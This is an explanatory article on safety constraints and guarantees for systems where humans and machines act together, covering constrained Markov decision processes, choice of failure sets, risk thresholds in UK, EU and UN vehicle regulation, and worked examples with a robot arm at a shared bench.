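# Safety constraints and guarantees for systems in which humans and machines act together

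## The joint system and the terms used to describe its safety

Safety constraints for human-machine systems are limits on the harm that may arise when a person and a machine act on the same situation. The methods come from control engineering, robotics and machine learning, and engineers apply them to factory robots, aircraft, cars and, more recently, AI assistants. The person, the machine and their surroundings make up one process, called the joint system, whose course depends on the actions of both the person and the machine. A designer can set what the machine does but can only predict or try to influence what the person does.

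For a long time industrial robots hardly raised this problem, because factories kept people away from them. *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics* (Eder, Harper and Leonards, 2014) explains that engineers then only had to show that the isolation worked, which is usually much easier than showing that the robot is safe. A robot that assists people at their workplace cannot be isolated in this way, so the assessment has to include the task, the workplace and the person. The current industrial standard, BSI's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the British edition of ISO 10218-2, also reflects this need. It avoids the term "collaborative robot" because engineers can verify only a whole application as collaborative, including its workpieces, program and supporting equipment. The robot alone counts as partly completed machinery.

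Anyone who sets or checks a safety requirement for such a system has to determine which requirement suits the system and what a claimed guarantee covers.

### A robot arm at a shared bench

A robot arm hands parts to a worker at a shared bench. The worker fits each part into a casing while the arm fetches the next. The arm can strike the worker's hand, pinch it against the bench or drop something heavy. Two other systems pose the same problem in a different form: a driver with an assistance system that steers and brakes part of the time, and a user with an AI agent that shops online with the user's money.

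The usual mathematical description of a machine that acts step by step is the Markov decision process. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, define it by five items, (S, A, P, r, γ), which at the bench would look like this:

- A state s, from the set S, describes the situation at one moment: where the arm and the worker's hands are, how fast they move, which part the gripper holds.
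- An action a, from the set A, is something the machine can do next, such as extending the gripper or holding still.
- The transition probability P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that state s′ comes next if the machine takes action a in state s.
- The reward r(s, a) is a score for each step, for example one point for every part that reaches the worker.
- The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a point ten steps away counts for about 0.35.

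A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. One complete run under a policy is a trajectory (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …). Because chance plays a part, the same policy can produce different trajectories, so its quality is commonly measured by the expected return, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]. This is the average total discounted reward over all possible trajectories, weighted by their probabilities. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the only goal is to find the policy with the highest J. The constrained version adds a limit on the expected total of a separate cost, such as the number of collisions.

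"Markov" means that the next state may depend on the present state and action, but not on how the system got there. Human behavior fits this restriction poorly. A worker whom the arm startled a minute ago may hesitate now, even though the arm and the worker's hands are in the same positions as before. *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control* (Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the probabilities of the human's next action depend on the whole history. The alternative is to include the relevant history in the state.

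### Two policies and one designer

So far the model has a single actor. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, write the two-actor version as a rule for the next state of the world:

s′ = f(s, aₘ, aₕ)

Here aₘ is the machine's action and aₕ is the human's. Each actor has a policy, πₘ and πₕ, and the designer chooses only πₘ. The human's policy is unknown, and part of the state is hidden, since a camera above the bench can locate a worker's hand but cannot detect the worker's intent. The two actors may also have different objectives. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, gives the robot and the human separate reward functions, each of which depends on both actions. The arm's reward might be based on parts per hour, while the worker might prefer a steady pace.

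If πₕ were known and fixed, the designer could fold the worker into the surroundings and go back to an ordinary Markov decision process:

P(s′ | s, aₘ) = Σ πₕ(aₕ | s) · P(s′ | s, aₘ, aₕ), summed over the human's actions aₕ

Suppose the worker reaches too early in one handover out of ten, and an early reach always ends in contact with the moving gripper. In the folded model, extending the arm leads to contact with probability 0.1. If the worker grows used to the arm and starts reaching early three times in ten, that probability rises to 0.3, even though the arm's program has not changed.

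### Why checking the machine alone does not settle safety

People change their behaviour around machines, sometimes within weeks. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (IIHS, 2024) reports two studies by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, and MIT's AgeLab. In one, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla for a month, covering a little more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot engaged. The car issued a reminder when the steering wheel's sensor failed to detect their hands, and escalated the warnings if they did not respond. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders rose by 26% per 1,000 miles and escalations fell by 64%. The drivers had learned the timing of the reminders, and around each alert they looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often than before, so counting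 only escalations would have given a false impression of improvement. The sample is small, the study measured attention rather than crashes, and the car had an older form of driver monitoring. But the second study found a similar pattern: 29 volunteers in a Volvo ate, groomed themselves and used their phones more often with the automation on than without it. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) gives the full account of that trial.

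A good test record can become unreliable for the same reason. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an autonomous car that has driven a million miles without a failure. The record supports a low estimate of the failure rate as long as conditions stay the same. If other drivers get used to such cars and start to drive more aggressively around them, the estimate may no longer hold.

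At the bench, the arm's behaviour affects what the worker does next. Dragan modelled people in a handover task as taking whichever grip is most comfortable at that moment, even if they then have to twist their arm or regrasp the object to put it down. A robot that plans with this model holds the object out so that the comfortable grip also suits the next step. An arm can also encourage a bad grip, however smoothly it moves, if it holds out a blade with the handle facing itself.

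Sometimes the human's reaction distorts the measurement used to limit the machine. Some flight systems adjust how much they assist according to the pilot's workload, which Uzun and Yildiz (2026), in *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, compute from the pilot's control command and its rate of change. When faulty assistance disturbs the aircraft, the pilot's response changes the measured workload, and a limit derived from that workload drifts with it, so the faulty assistance can keep passing the check. Uzun and Yildiz instead derive the limit from a model of the same pilot and aircraft flying without assistance. In simulations of an F-16, this stopped the drift.

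A separate difficulty, which would exist even if people never reacted, is that an action can be harmless when the machine takes it and still make a later harm unavoidable. Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a car that accelerates towards stopped traffic. As an illustration, suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, is 110 metres from the last stationary vehicle, and can brake at 6 metres per second squared. It needs 75 metres to stop (speed squared, divided by twice the braking rate). If it holds its speed for one more second, 80 metres remain and it can still stop. If it spends that second accelerating at 2 metres per second squared, it reaches 32 metres per second with 79 metres left, and now needs about 85. A check of the present distance would find a comfortable gap, but the car will hit the traffic at nearly 9 metres per second even under full braking.

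Conversation can have the same structure. In another example from Bajcsy and Fisac, a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn, and the chatbot recommends microwaving the kernels in a bowl. The words themselves harm nobody, but following the advice becomes dangerous when the child picks a metal bowl.

A useful safety requirement must therefore cover future states as well as the present one. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) distinguishes the states that violate no constraint now from the safe set, the smaller set of states from which the control system can avoid failure forever.

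### Criterion, constraint, guarantee and assumption

"The arm is safe" can mean several things, and arguments about safety often go wrong because one person means that the arm meets a standard and another means that there is a proof of its safety.

The *criterion* is the standard people use to call the system safe, stated in ordinary words, such as "the arm must not injure the worker". The *constraint* is that criterion written as mathematics. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which deals with driver assistance in motor racing, uses a margin function g that is negative in exactly the states that count as harm (the failure set), such as a car off the track or in contact with another. At the bench, g(s) might be the distance between hand and gripper minus 10 centimetres while the gripper moves, and the constraint would be g(sₜ) ≥ 0 at every step t. This constraint does not rule out every injury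 that the criterion forbids. If the arm drops a casting on the worker's foot while the hand is half a metre away, the constraint holds but the worker is injured.

A *guarantee* is a statement that the requirement will be met, together with the conditions under which someone has shown this. For the arm, it could be that the gap never falls below 10 centimetres, provided the hand moves no faster than 2 metres per second and the camera reading is at most 50 milliseconds old. Each of those conditions is an *assumption*. If the worker lunges at 3 metres per second to catch a falling part, the guarantee does not cover the lunge, so the lunge does not refute it.

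Dalrymple and colleagues' framework for AI systems makes a similar separation. A safety specification sets out which effects are acceptable, a world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a verifier supplies a proof or a bound on the probability of violation. The world model includes the designer's assumptions about people, and a correct proof can mislead if those assumptions are wrong. For example, Uzun and Yildiz prove that their method keeps workload within its limits, but the proof assumes a well-trained pilot whose responses follow a fixed linear equation.

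Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish two kinds of guarantee. An if-then certificate allows failure only if an assumption is violated, while a statistical assurance leaves some chance of failure even when every assumption holds. They expect systems built on generative AI to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a system's safety can depend on assumptions about how people will respond. Its MCAS software could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. Boeing's safety assessments assumed that the pilots would take "immediate and appropriate" corrective action, as Shepardson (2019) reported. After two fatal crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) raised the concern that the accident pilots had not responded as the hazard assessments assumed. It also pointed out that the regulator's guidance allowed such assumptions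 without giving clear direction on them, and called for better ways to validate them.

### Average, probability one and every allowed action

Similar-looking constraints can provide very different guarantees, depending on how chance is handled. Suppose rolling a six on a die carries a penalty of 6 units and rolling any other number carries none. Three requirements illustrate the difference.

| How the face comes up | The average cost is at most 1 | No six, with probability one | No six, for every allowed face |
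|---|---|---|---|
| A fair die; all six faces allowed | Met: 6 × 1/6 = 1 | Not met | Not met |
| A loaded die on which a six has probability zero; all six faces allowed | Met | Met | Not met |
| A person sets the die by hand; the rules allow only one to five | Met | Met | Met |

The fair die satisfies the limit on the average although one roll in six costs the full amount. Over ten rolls, the average per roll is still 1, but the chance of at least one six is about 84%. The loaded die passes the second test because its loading makes a six unlikely. It still has a six, however, and if somebody sets the die by hand, the probabilities no longer apply. Only the third requirement covers a person who chooses the outcome, and its result holds only as long as the rule against sixes does.

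At the bench, the worker's next reach takes the place of the die. With c for the cost of a step and d for the limit, the three requirements become:

- Average: E[Σ c(sₜ, aₘ, aₕ)] ≤ d.
- Probability one: Pr(g(sₜ) ≥ 0 at every step t) = 1. Mathematicians also say "almost surely".
- Every allowed action: g(sₜ) ≥ 0 at every step t, whatever sequence of actions the human picks from a stated set.

The last is a worst-case requirement, since a machine policy that prevents failure under the most dangerous allowed sequence of human actions prevents it under all of them. Bajcsy and Fisac compute it as a game against an imaginary opponent who chooses the human's actions to cause a failure. The same machine policy must work against every allowed human policy, including ones the designer never observed.

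Each requirement calls for different knowledge about the worker. To compute the average, the designer needs the probabilities of the worker's actions. For the probability-one requirement, the designer needs to know only which actions have no chance of occurring, but a mistake about this invalidates the claim. The worst case requires no probabilities, but the designer must decide which actions to include in the allowed set. If the set includes every movement a human arm can make, the only policy that passes may be one that keeps the gripper still whenever someone is near, which prevents injuries but means the robot hands over very few parts.

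## Deciding which harms to exclude and how much risk to accept

A designer has to choose the failure set first, because every later calculation depends on it and no later proof will cover a harm that was left out. At the bench, some entries are obvious, such as a crushed finger or a casting dropped on the worker's foot. Others are debatable, such as the arm brushing the worker's sleeve, startling the worker without contact, or setting a pace that leaves the worker with a bad wrist after a year.

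Harms are sometimes excluded by default because the available statistics don't count them. Companies that run driverless taxis, for instance, mostly report crashes. In *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story*, Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, accept that these cars crash less than human drivers do. But they point out that a ride can go badly wrong without a collision. A car might, for example, let a passenger out at a dangerous spot.

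### Needs as constraints, values as objectives

Bajcsy and Fisac propose separating human values from critical needs. Values, such as comfort or a low price, go into the objective, where the machine may trade one against another. Critical needs become hard constraints, because violating them could do unacceptable and often irreparable damage. They define safety as keeping the person's critical needs satisfied at all times. Their examples of failure are physical injury, financial ruin, social ostracism and psychological harm.

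If the agent that shops with the user's money pays £4 too much for a kettle, the user loses some value, and the agent may accept that loss for faster delivery. Spending the rent money violates a need, and no discount makes up for it. An overpayment of £200 could be either, depending on the user's bank balance, so the designer still has to decide when a loss of value becomes a violated need.

The choice of which harms to exclude matters a great deal because a machine cannot trade a hard constraint against anything else. If the constraint must hold on every trajectory, a policy that enters the failure set once in a billion runs ranks below one that never does, however much more useful it is. That ranking may be right when the failure is a crushed hand, but if the failure set also includes brushing someone's sleeve, a robot arm must stop to avoid that too. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues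 (2026) warn in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* that robots which only avoid contact may halt or withdraw so often that people cannot work with them. Some useful tasks also require touch. Designers who use hard constraints therefore still trade safety against usefulness, but they do so earlier, when they choose what counts as failure.

Needs can also conflict, and then no policy satisfies them all. A shuttle bus may have to brake hard to avoid a collision, but hard braking may throw its standing passengers to the floor. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. To determine which collisions a vehicle with standing or unbelted passengers must avoid, it uses a maximum braking rate of 2.4 metres per second squared when another vehicle cuts in, and 6 for pedestrians and cyclists. In effect, the regulators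 accepted a greater risk of passengers falling in order to protect pedestrians and cyclists.

When the vehicle can no longer avoid a collision, the same regulation allows the system to switch to reducing the severity of the impact, but only if the manufacturer can demonstrate that this makes the occupants and other road users safer. Any designer who relies on hard constraints needs a similar order of priority for situations in which the constraints cannot all be met.

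The harms a system can exclude also depend on what the machine can detect. A driver-assistance system can register a collision, but a chatbot may have no sign that a remark has hurt someone. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore distinguish the true failure set from the inferred one, which contains the situations that the machine assesses as possible failures. In practice, a constraint can only keep the system out of the inferred set, so a harm that is never reflected in the machine's data can occur without breaching the constraint.

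### Four ways of specifying a failure

Bajcsy and Fisac describe four ways of telling a machine what counts as failure, depending on whether a need is common to everyone or specific to one person, and whether people state it or leave it unsaid.

*Factory rules* cover shared needs that designers or public bodies write down. An early example is constitutional AI, a training method in which a model learns from designers' examples to identify responses that are harmful, illegal or dangerous. At the bench, a factory rule might forbid the gripper to close while a hand is inside it. An assessor can read and test such a rule, but it helps only if it suits the situation and the machine recognises that situation. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) describes how a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian across a San Francisco street. The perception software had misclassified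 the situation, and instead of keeping the car still, the planning software pulled it over, which is sensible after many collisions but disastrous when a person is caught on the car.

Bajcsy and Fisac suggest questioning a generative model about *common sense* safety needs, such as not being electrocuted, which nobody writes down. When they asked GPT-4 about a metal bowl in a microwave, it warned of sparks and fire. When they showed it a picture of a bowl inside an open microwave, it answered that this was generally not a hazard as long as the bowl was microwave-safe. They call this evidence anecdotal, and newer models have long since replaced GPT-4. Even with better models, the failure set is not written down anywhere, so an assessor can only sample it by asking questions, and differently worded questions may produce different answers.

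Personal needs require another source, such as *direct feedback* from the user. A user with a severe allergy can state it, correct the machine's suggestions or label them as harmful. This works only if the user knows about the need and mentions it before it leads to harm. Some people also have reasons not to disclose a need. For example, a worker with a weak wrist may not want the employer's robot to have a record of it.

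The last method, *need reading*, infers a personal need from behaviour. A future chatbot might pick up cues that a topic distresses a user who has never said so. But behaviour reflects wishes as well as needs. The drivers in the IIHS study who looked away from the road around each reminder acted as if they wanted fewer reminders, yet they still needed to watch the road. A system that learned only from their behaviour might relax the constraint for the drivers it should protect. Designers can limit this damage by letting feedback and inference add harms to the failure set but never remove any that are in the factory rules.

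### Which kinds of robot safety can become a number

Robots increasingly use foundation models, large networks trained on broad data, to interpret scenes, plan tasks and sometimes control movement directly. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the safety of these robots into action safety, decision safety and human-centred safety.

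Action safety concerns physical limits, such as those on collisions, joint angles and contact force. It is the easiest kind to measure. Pagliarani and colleagues express a force limit as a margin:

ρ = 1 − F / Fₘₐₓ

The safety margin for a contact is 1 − F/Fₘₐₓ, where F is the contact force and Fₘₐₓ is the highest force allowed. With an illustrative limit of 100 newtons, a contact of 80 newtons gives a margin of 0.2, and a contact of 120 newtons gives −0.2, which violates the limit. Somebody has to choose Fₘₐₓ, and the right value depends on the person and the part of the body. Pagliarani and colleagues mention a robot working near a premature infant's head, where general limits would not help in choosing that value.

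Decision safety concerns whether an action makes sense in its context. Kim and colleagues give the example of a robot that places a soft toy on a hot stove. The robot may do this without exceeding its joint limits or colliding with anything, so a physical safety filter would miss the danger, as it would when a robot hands someone a knife. Once someone has thought of a case, designers can turn it into a limit. "Do not pour coffee too fast" becomes a maximum flow rate, and the toy rule becomes a forbidden pairing of object and place. But there are always more cases to add. Tests can measure how often a robot obeys the listed rules, but not how many rules are missing.

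Human-centred safety means that people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over time, so that the physical, cognitive and social risks remain acceptable. Kim and colleagues doubt that fixed constraints can capture this, because perceived safety differs between people and situations and changes as people adapt. People in the same room may also need the robot to do incompatible things.

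Parts of it can still be measured. Pagliarani and colleagues define *legibility* as the probability that an observer assigns to the robot's real goal after seeing its motion so far, averaged over the movement with more weight on the early moments. Suppose the arm reaches for one of two trays, and the observer gives the correct tray a probability of 0.5 at first and 0.9 a moment later. If the first moment counts double, the score is (2 × 0.5 + 0.9) / 3, or about 0.63. *Predictability* measures how well the whole movement matches what the observer would have expected, given the goal. Raising one score can lower the other, since an exaggerated swing to the left makes the goal obvious but is not what the observer would expect. Both scores depend on a model of what observers expect, and Pagliarani and colleagues treat estimates from such models as proxies that need testing on real people. The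 scores are therefore useful as design targets but weak as hard constraints.

### Four thresholds for acceptable risk

Real machines sometimes fail, so even a well-chosen failure set needs a limit on how often failure is tolerable. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a British government consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, calls it unrealistic to expect no collisions at all. Regulators and official advisers use four kinds of threshold.

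**An absolute failure rate.** Suppose the limit is one dangerous failure per million operating hours, and a company runs 1,000 robots for 2,000 hours a year each:

1,000 × 2,000 = 2,000,000 hours a year

2,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 2 dangerous failures a year

This means an average of one dangerous failure in 500 years for somebody who works beside a single robot, and two a year for the company. If the failures are independent, the company will have none in about one year in seven and five or more in about one year in nineteen, even though the fleet meets the limit throughout. At the same rate, a fleet of 10,000 robots would average 20 failures a year. An hourly limit for each robot therefore protects the individual worker but does not cap the total number of failures across the fleet.

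The EU's 2022 regulation gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, or one death per ten million hours. At that rate, a thousand vehicles with the working hours above would cause 0.2 deaths a year, or one every five years. The figure is in a footnote and does not bind manufacturers, who may use another measure if they can show that it creates no unreasonable risk. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) has since amended these rules. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment took effect on 24 March and removed the cap on vehicle numbers for automated valet parking. Its recitals, reproduced by Europalov, also mention changes to several definitions, so anyone applying the 2022 wording should check it against the consolidated text.

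**As low as reasonably practicable.** Britain's Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to protect their employees "so far as is reasonably practicable". Under British case law, an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. If a £200 sensor would halve the dangerous failures in the fleet of 1,000 robots, fitting it to every robot would cost £200,000 and prevent ten failures over ten years, or £20,000 per failure prevented. If such a failure can crush a hand, the employer would struggle to argue that this cost is grossly disproportionate, even though the fleet already meets the limit of one per million hours. If each sensor cost £20,000, preventing each failure would cost £2 million, and the employer would have a better case for not fitting them.

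Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write its safety principles so that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes that this is already a legal benchmark for human drivers. The draft principles of June 2026 set that level of safety as the minimum. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) gave 9 September as the closing date for consultation on the draft and expects the final statement to go before Parliament in 2027.

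A draft UN regulation on automated driving contains the same general standard. It also requires manufacturers to demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk (UN News, 2026). The United Nations (2026) notified the participating countries of the draft on 30 July. The draft counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so the objection period was still open in early December 2026.

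The Department for Transport considers this a higher standard than average driving, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. It cites research by the driverless-taxi company Waymo that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. The department takes this as evidence that the cars outperform average drivers, but the research does not establish that they match careful ones.

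A careful and competent driver has no agreed numerical definition. The department decided against setting a numerical target because British trials are too small to yield statistically significant results, collision risk varies by road type, and crash figures are available only after a vehicle is in use. The draft instead lists behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a different standard, a driver good enough to enter the national training programme for driving examiners. Proposed guidance on the UN regulation, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, leaves manufacturers to explain how they determine and apply the concept. It does not treat any one approach as better, so two manufacturers could claim to meet the same standard using quite different tests.

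In 2017 a German government ethics commission recommended licensing automated vehicles only if they promise less harm than human driving, "a positive balance of risks". The guideline, quoted in Open Road Law Blog's *Driverless vehicles will be here as soon as they are safe enough* (2019), is advisory. The EU's 2022 regulation has a slightly weaker test. It defines risk as unreasonable if the overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions, so equal risk passes. Britain's 2024 Act combines two thresholds, one of which aims for better road safety in the country as a whole than there would be without the vehicles.

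### When the thresholds disagree

A machine can be safer than the average driver but less safe than a careful one. Suppose average drivers cause 100 injuries over a certain distance, careful drivers cause 60, and the machine causes 80. Replacing average drivers with the machine would prevent a fifth of the injuries, but a regulator who requires it to be as safe as a careful driver would have to refuse it. The Department for Transport uses a similar argument against a standard higher than "careful and competent", saying it would delay deployment and the expected safety gains.

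Critics think the present bar is too low. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer*, a newsletter article, notes that human driving led to more than 40,000 deaths in 2023 and calls for automated driving to be about ten times safer overall. It also says the system must not perform worse than human drivers in any single operational design domain, the set of conditions for which it is designed. Otherwise a company could use a good average to hide dangerous performance in some conditions or neighbourhoods.

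A good total can also hide a shift of risk from one group to another. In this invented example, automated vehicles protect their occupants well but detect pedestrians and cyclists badly:

| Injuries per year | Human drivers | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle occupants | 80 | 40 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 20 | 35 |
| Total | 100 | 75 |

The total falls by a quarter, so the vehicles pass a test of net harm. They also meet the EU's 2022 definition if the manual vehicles are comparable, since that definition pools occupants with everyone else. But injuries to pedestrians and cyclists rise by 75%. Under the sixth of Britain's draft principles, vehicles should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk for Automated Vehicle Safety* likewise argues that net risk is not enough to decide whether a vehicle is acceptable,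 and adds legal, regulatory and wider ethical considerations.

The newsletter's second condition might miss the problem, because it separates results by driving conditions and not by victim. Total injuries could fall in every set of driving conditions while injuries to pedestrians rose in all of them. Ruling out that shift requires a separate limit for each group, such as no more than 20 injuries a year to people outside the vehicles. The British wording is less exact because the draft does not define "disproportionate", and a manufacturer could argue that a rise from 20 to 22 is acceptable if the total falls far enough.

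The thresholds can also diverge over time, because an absolute rate stays the same when human drivers improve, whereas a comparison with them becomes stricter. Britain aims to cut deaths and serious injuries on its roads by 65% by 2035. If better driving alone achieved that, with total mileage unchanged, a vehicle that only matched today's drivers would cause nearly three times as much serious harm per mile as human drivers in 2035.

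### Who sets the limit and who bears the risk

In Britain, Parliament has set the aims for self-driving vehicles. The Secretary of State for Transport writes the standard, decides whether each type of vehicle meets it and must report on the fleet every year. The EU's 2022 rules and the proposed UN guidance give manufacturers more influence, since they may propose the measure an authority then uses to judge them. This uses the builders' knowledge of the system, but it also lets the party that gains most from approval make the first proposal. The public has had some influence in Britain. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the "competent and careful" standard and 39% opposed it. Participants in later government workshops gave it moderate support but often found the phrase ambiguous.

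The people exposed to a risk often don't set the limit on it. Under the driver-assistance rules published on EUR-Lex, the driver remains responsible. According to the same rules, the better a system works, the more drivers trust it and the less they supervise it. Drivers are therefore responsible for lapses of attention that the system encourages. A worker beside a robot arm can at least receive training and report near misses, but the employer gets most of the benefit from a faster arm, and workers who refuse to work beside it may lose their jobs.

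Bystanders have the least say. A pedestrian has not chosen the driverless taxi, gains nothing from the ride and usually has no way to give it feedback. Of Bajcsy and Fisac's four methods, direct feedback and need reading depend on contact with a particular person over time, so only the other two, factory rules and common sense, can protect a stranger in the street. Pagliarani and colleagues ask that every safety claim specify the intended users, the task, the surroundings, the permitted kinds of contact and any assumed training or protective equipment. A claim for the bench that assumes a trained worker in safety boots does not cover a cleaner who walks past in trainers.

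## Limiting average harm with a constrained Markov decision process

The constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is the most common way to write a limit on average harm in a form that a computer can solve. It keeps the states, actions, transition probabilities and reward of an ordinary Markov decision process. It adds a cost function c(s, a), which scores harm separately from reward, and a limit d. Kushwaha and colleagues credit the standard theory to Eitan Altman, who set it out in 1999. The designer looks for the policy π that solves this problem:

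maximise J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)]

subject to C(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d

If c is 1 whenever the gripper touches the worker's hand and 0 otherwise, C(π) is the expected number of contacts, with later ones discounted. A designer who wants to limit several harms gives each its own cost function and limit.

### The handover calculation

Suppose the arm can hand over a part in two ways. A fast handover earns 10 points and causes 0.05 expected contacts, or one in twenty handovers. A slow one earns 6 points and causes 0.01. The limit is 0.02 contacts per handover. If the arm uses the fast motion in a share p of handovers, then on average:

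reward = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

contacts = 0.05p + 0.01(1 − p) = 0.01 + 0.04p

The contacts stay within 0.02 as long as p is at most 0.25. The reward rises with p, so the best permitted policy is to move fast a quarter of the time, which earns 7 points and reaches the limit. An arm that had to use the same motion every time would have to move slowly and earn 6. If the limit were below 0.01, the problem would have no solution, because even the slow motion would exceed it.

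The extra point comes from a weighted coin toss before each handover. If a hundred workers each take one part, about 25 will by chance get the fast motion and face two and a half times the permitted average risk. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, a blog post from 2020, calls randomisation "too hard to sell" in many applications. Drawing the choices from a recorded pseudorandom sequence makes them reproducible, but chance would still be the only explanation for why an injured worker got the fast motion. The post also proves that deciding whether any non-random policy meets the limits is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case quickly.

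A fixed rotation of three slow handovers and one fast one has the same long-run average, and the worker can learn when to expect the fast one. The rotation doesn't lower the risk of the fast motion itself. To lower that risk, a designer needs a stricter criterion than an average, such as a chance constraint or an almost-sure constraint.

### Solving the problem as a linear programme

With more states, the designer can no longer find the answer from a single share p. The standard method works with how often each state and action occur together:

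x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

This is the discounted share of time in which the system is in state s and the machine takes action a. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares, so the CMDP becomes a linear programme, a type of problem for which fast solvers exist:

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)

subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)d

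and, for every state s, Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ)ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s | s′, a′) x(s′, a′)

No share may be negative, and ρ(s) is the probability of starting in state s. The last equation requires the time spent in a state to match the starts there plus the arrivals from other states. Dividing x(s, a) by the total for its state gives the policy, π(a | s).

The same division explains why the machine doesn't need to remember earlier steps. Dividing the shares of any policy, even one that uses the past, gives a policy that depends only on the present state. This new policy has the same shares, and therefore the same reward and cost. Such policies are called stationary, and *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* (1994) shows that they are also optimal with a countably infinite number of states.

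At the bench, suppose a camera can tell whether the worker is watching the gripper, which is the case in half of the handovers whatever the arm does. The rewards are the same as before, and the expected contacts are:

| | Worker watching | Worker not watching |
|---|---|---|
| Fast handover | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Slow handover | 0.002 | 0.018 |

The averages are still 0.05 and 0.01, but the arm can now choose its speed based on whether the worker is watching. The best policy is to move fast whenever the worker is watching and one time in six when the worker is not. It earns 8.33 points instead of 7 and causes exactly 0.02 contacts on average.

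However, workers who are not watching now face 0.03 contacts per handover, while those who are watching face 0.01. The constraint allows this because it limits only the average across both groups. A second limit of 0.02 for workers who are not watching would reduce the reward to about 8.06 points.

### A price for each contact

The other standard method gives the cost a price. A number λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier, turns reward and cost into a single score:

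L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

For a fixed λ, maximising this score is an ordinary Markov decision process with the reward r − λc. In the first version of the handover problem, a multiplier of 100 makes the two motions equally good:

fast: 10 − 100 × 0.05 = 5

slow: 6 − 100 × 0.01 = 5

If the multiplier is below 100, the arm should always move fast, and if it is above 100, the arm should always move slowly. The multiplier also measures how many points a looser limit would add. Raising the limit from 0.02 to 0.03 contacts would let the arm move fast half the time and earn 8 points, a gain of 100 × 0.01 = 1 point. Setting the limit at 0.02 therefore treats one avoided contact as worth 100 points, or the extra output of 25 fast handovers. If an employer thinks a contact is worse than that, the limit is too high.

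Setting the multiplier λ correctly isn't enough to determine the right policy. At λ = 100, every mixture of the two motions has the same score, including the policy that always moves fast and causes 0.05 contacts. The 2020 blog post calls it a serious flaw to assume that a designer can find the best multiplier, build it into the reward and forget the constraint.

The multiplier λ is still useful for finding the best achievable reward. For any λ, the maximum of L is at least as large as the best reward within the limit. In the bench example, the maximum is 8.5 for λ = 50, 7 for λ = 100 and 8 for λ = 200, and the lowest of these equals the best reward within the limit. Altman proved that, under suitable conditions, the lowest maximum over all λ equals this best reward. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) extends this result to a general class of policies and shows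 that the two values are close for neural networks that are flexible enough.

### Training when the states are too many to list

The linear programme needs every transition probability and a variable for each state-action pair. A robot that works from camera images has far too many states for that, so engineers use reinforcement learning, in which the machine improves its policy by trial and error.

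Lagrangian training alternates between two steps. It improves the policy for the current price, then adjusts the price with a step size α:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d))

The multiplier λ rises while the policy's average harm is over the limit and falls while it is under. In the bench example, take a step size of α = 1,000, start at λ = 5 and assume that the policy always settles on the better motion for the current λ. The arm moves fast at first, so λ climbs by 30 at a time through 35, 65 and 95 to 125. The slow motion is then better, and λ drops by 10 at a time until it is back at 95. The cycle then repeats, with one fast round for every three slow ones. Harm averaged over the cycle exactly meets the limit, but in each round the policy is either too dangerous or slower than it needs to be.

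Real training changes the policy more gradually but can overshoot in a similar way. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports that ordinary Lagrangian training broke the limit about 90% of the time on one simulated driving task and 47% on another. A new rule for adjusting the penalty weight, borrowed from control engineering, lowered these figures to 50% and 21%. The improvement is large, but these rates are still high for a machine that learns beside people.

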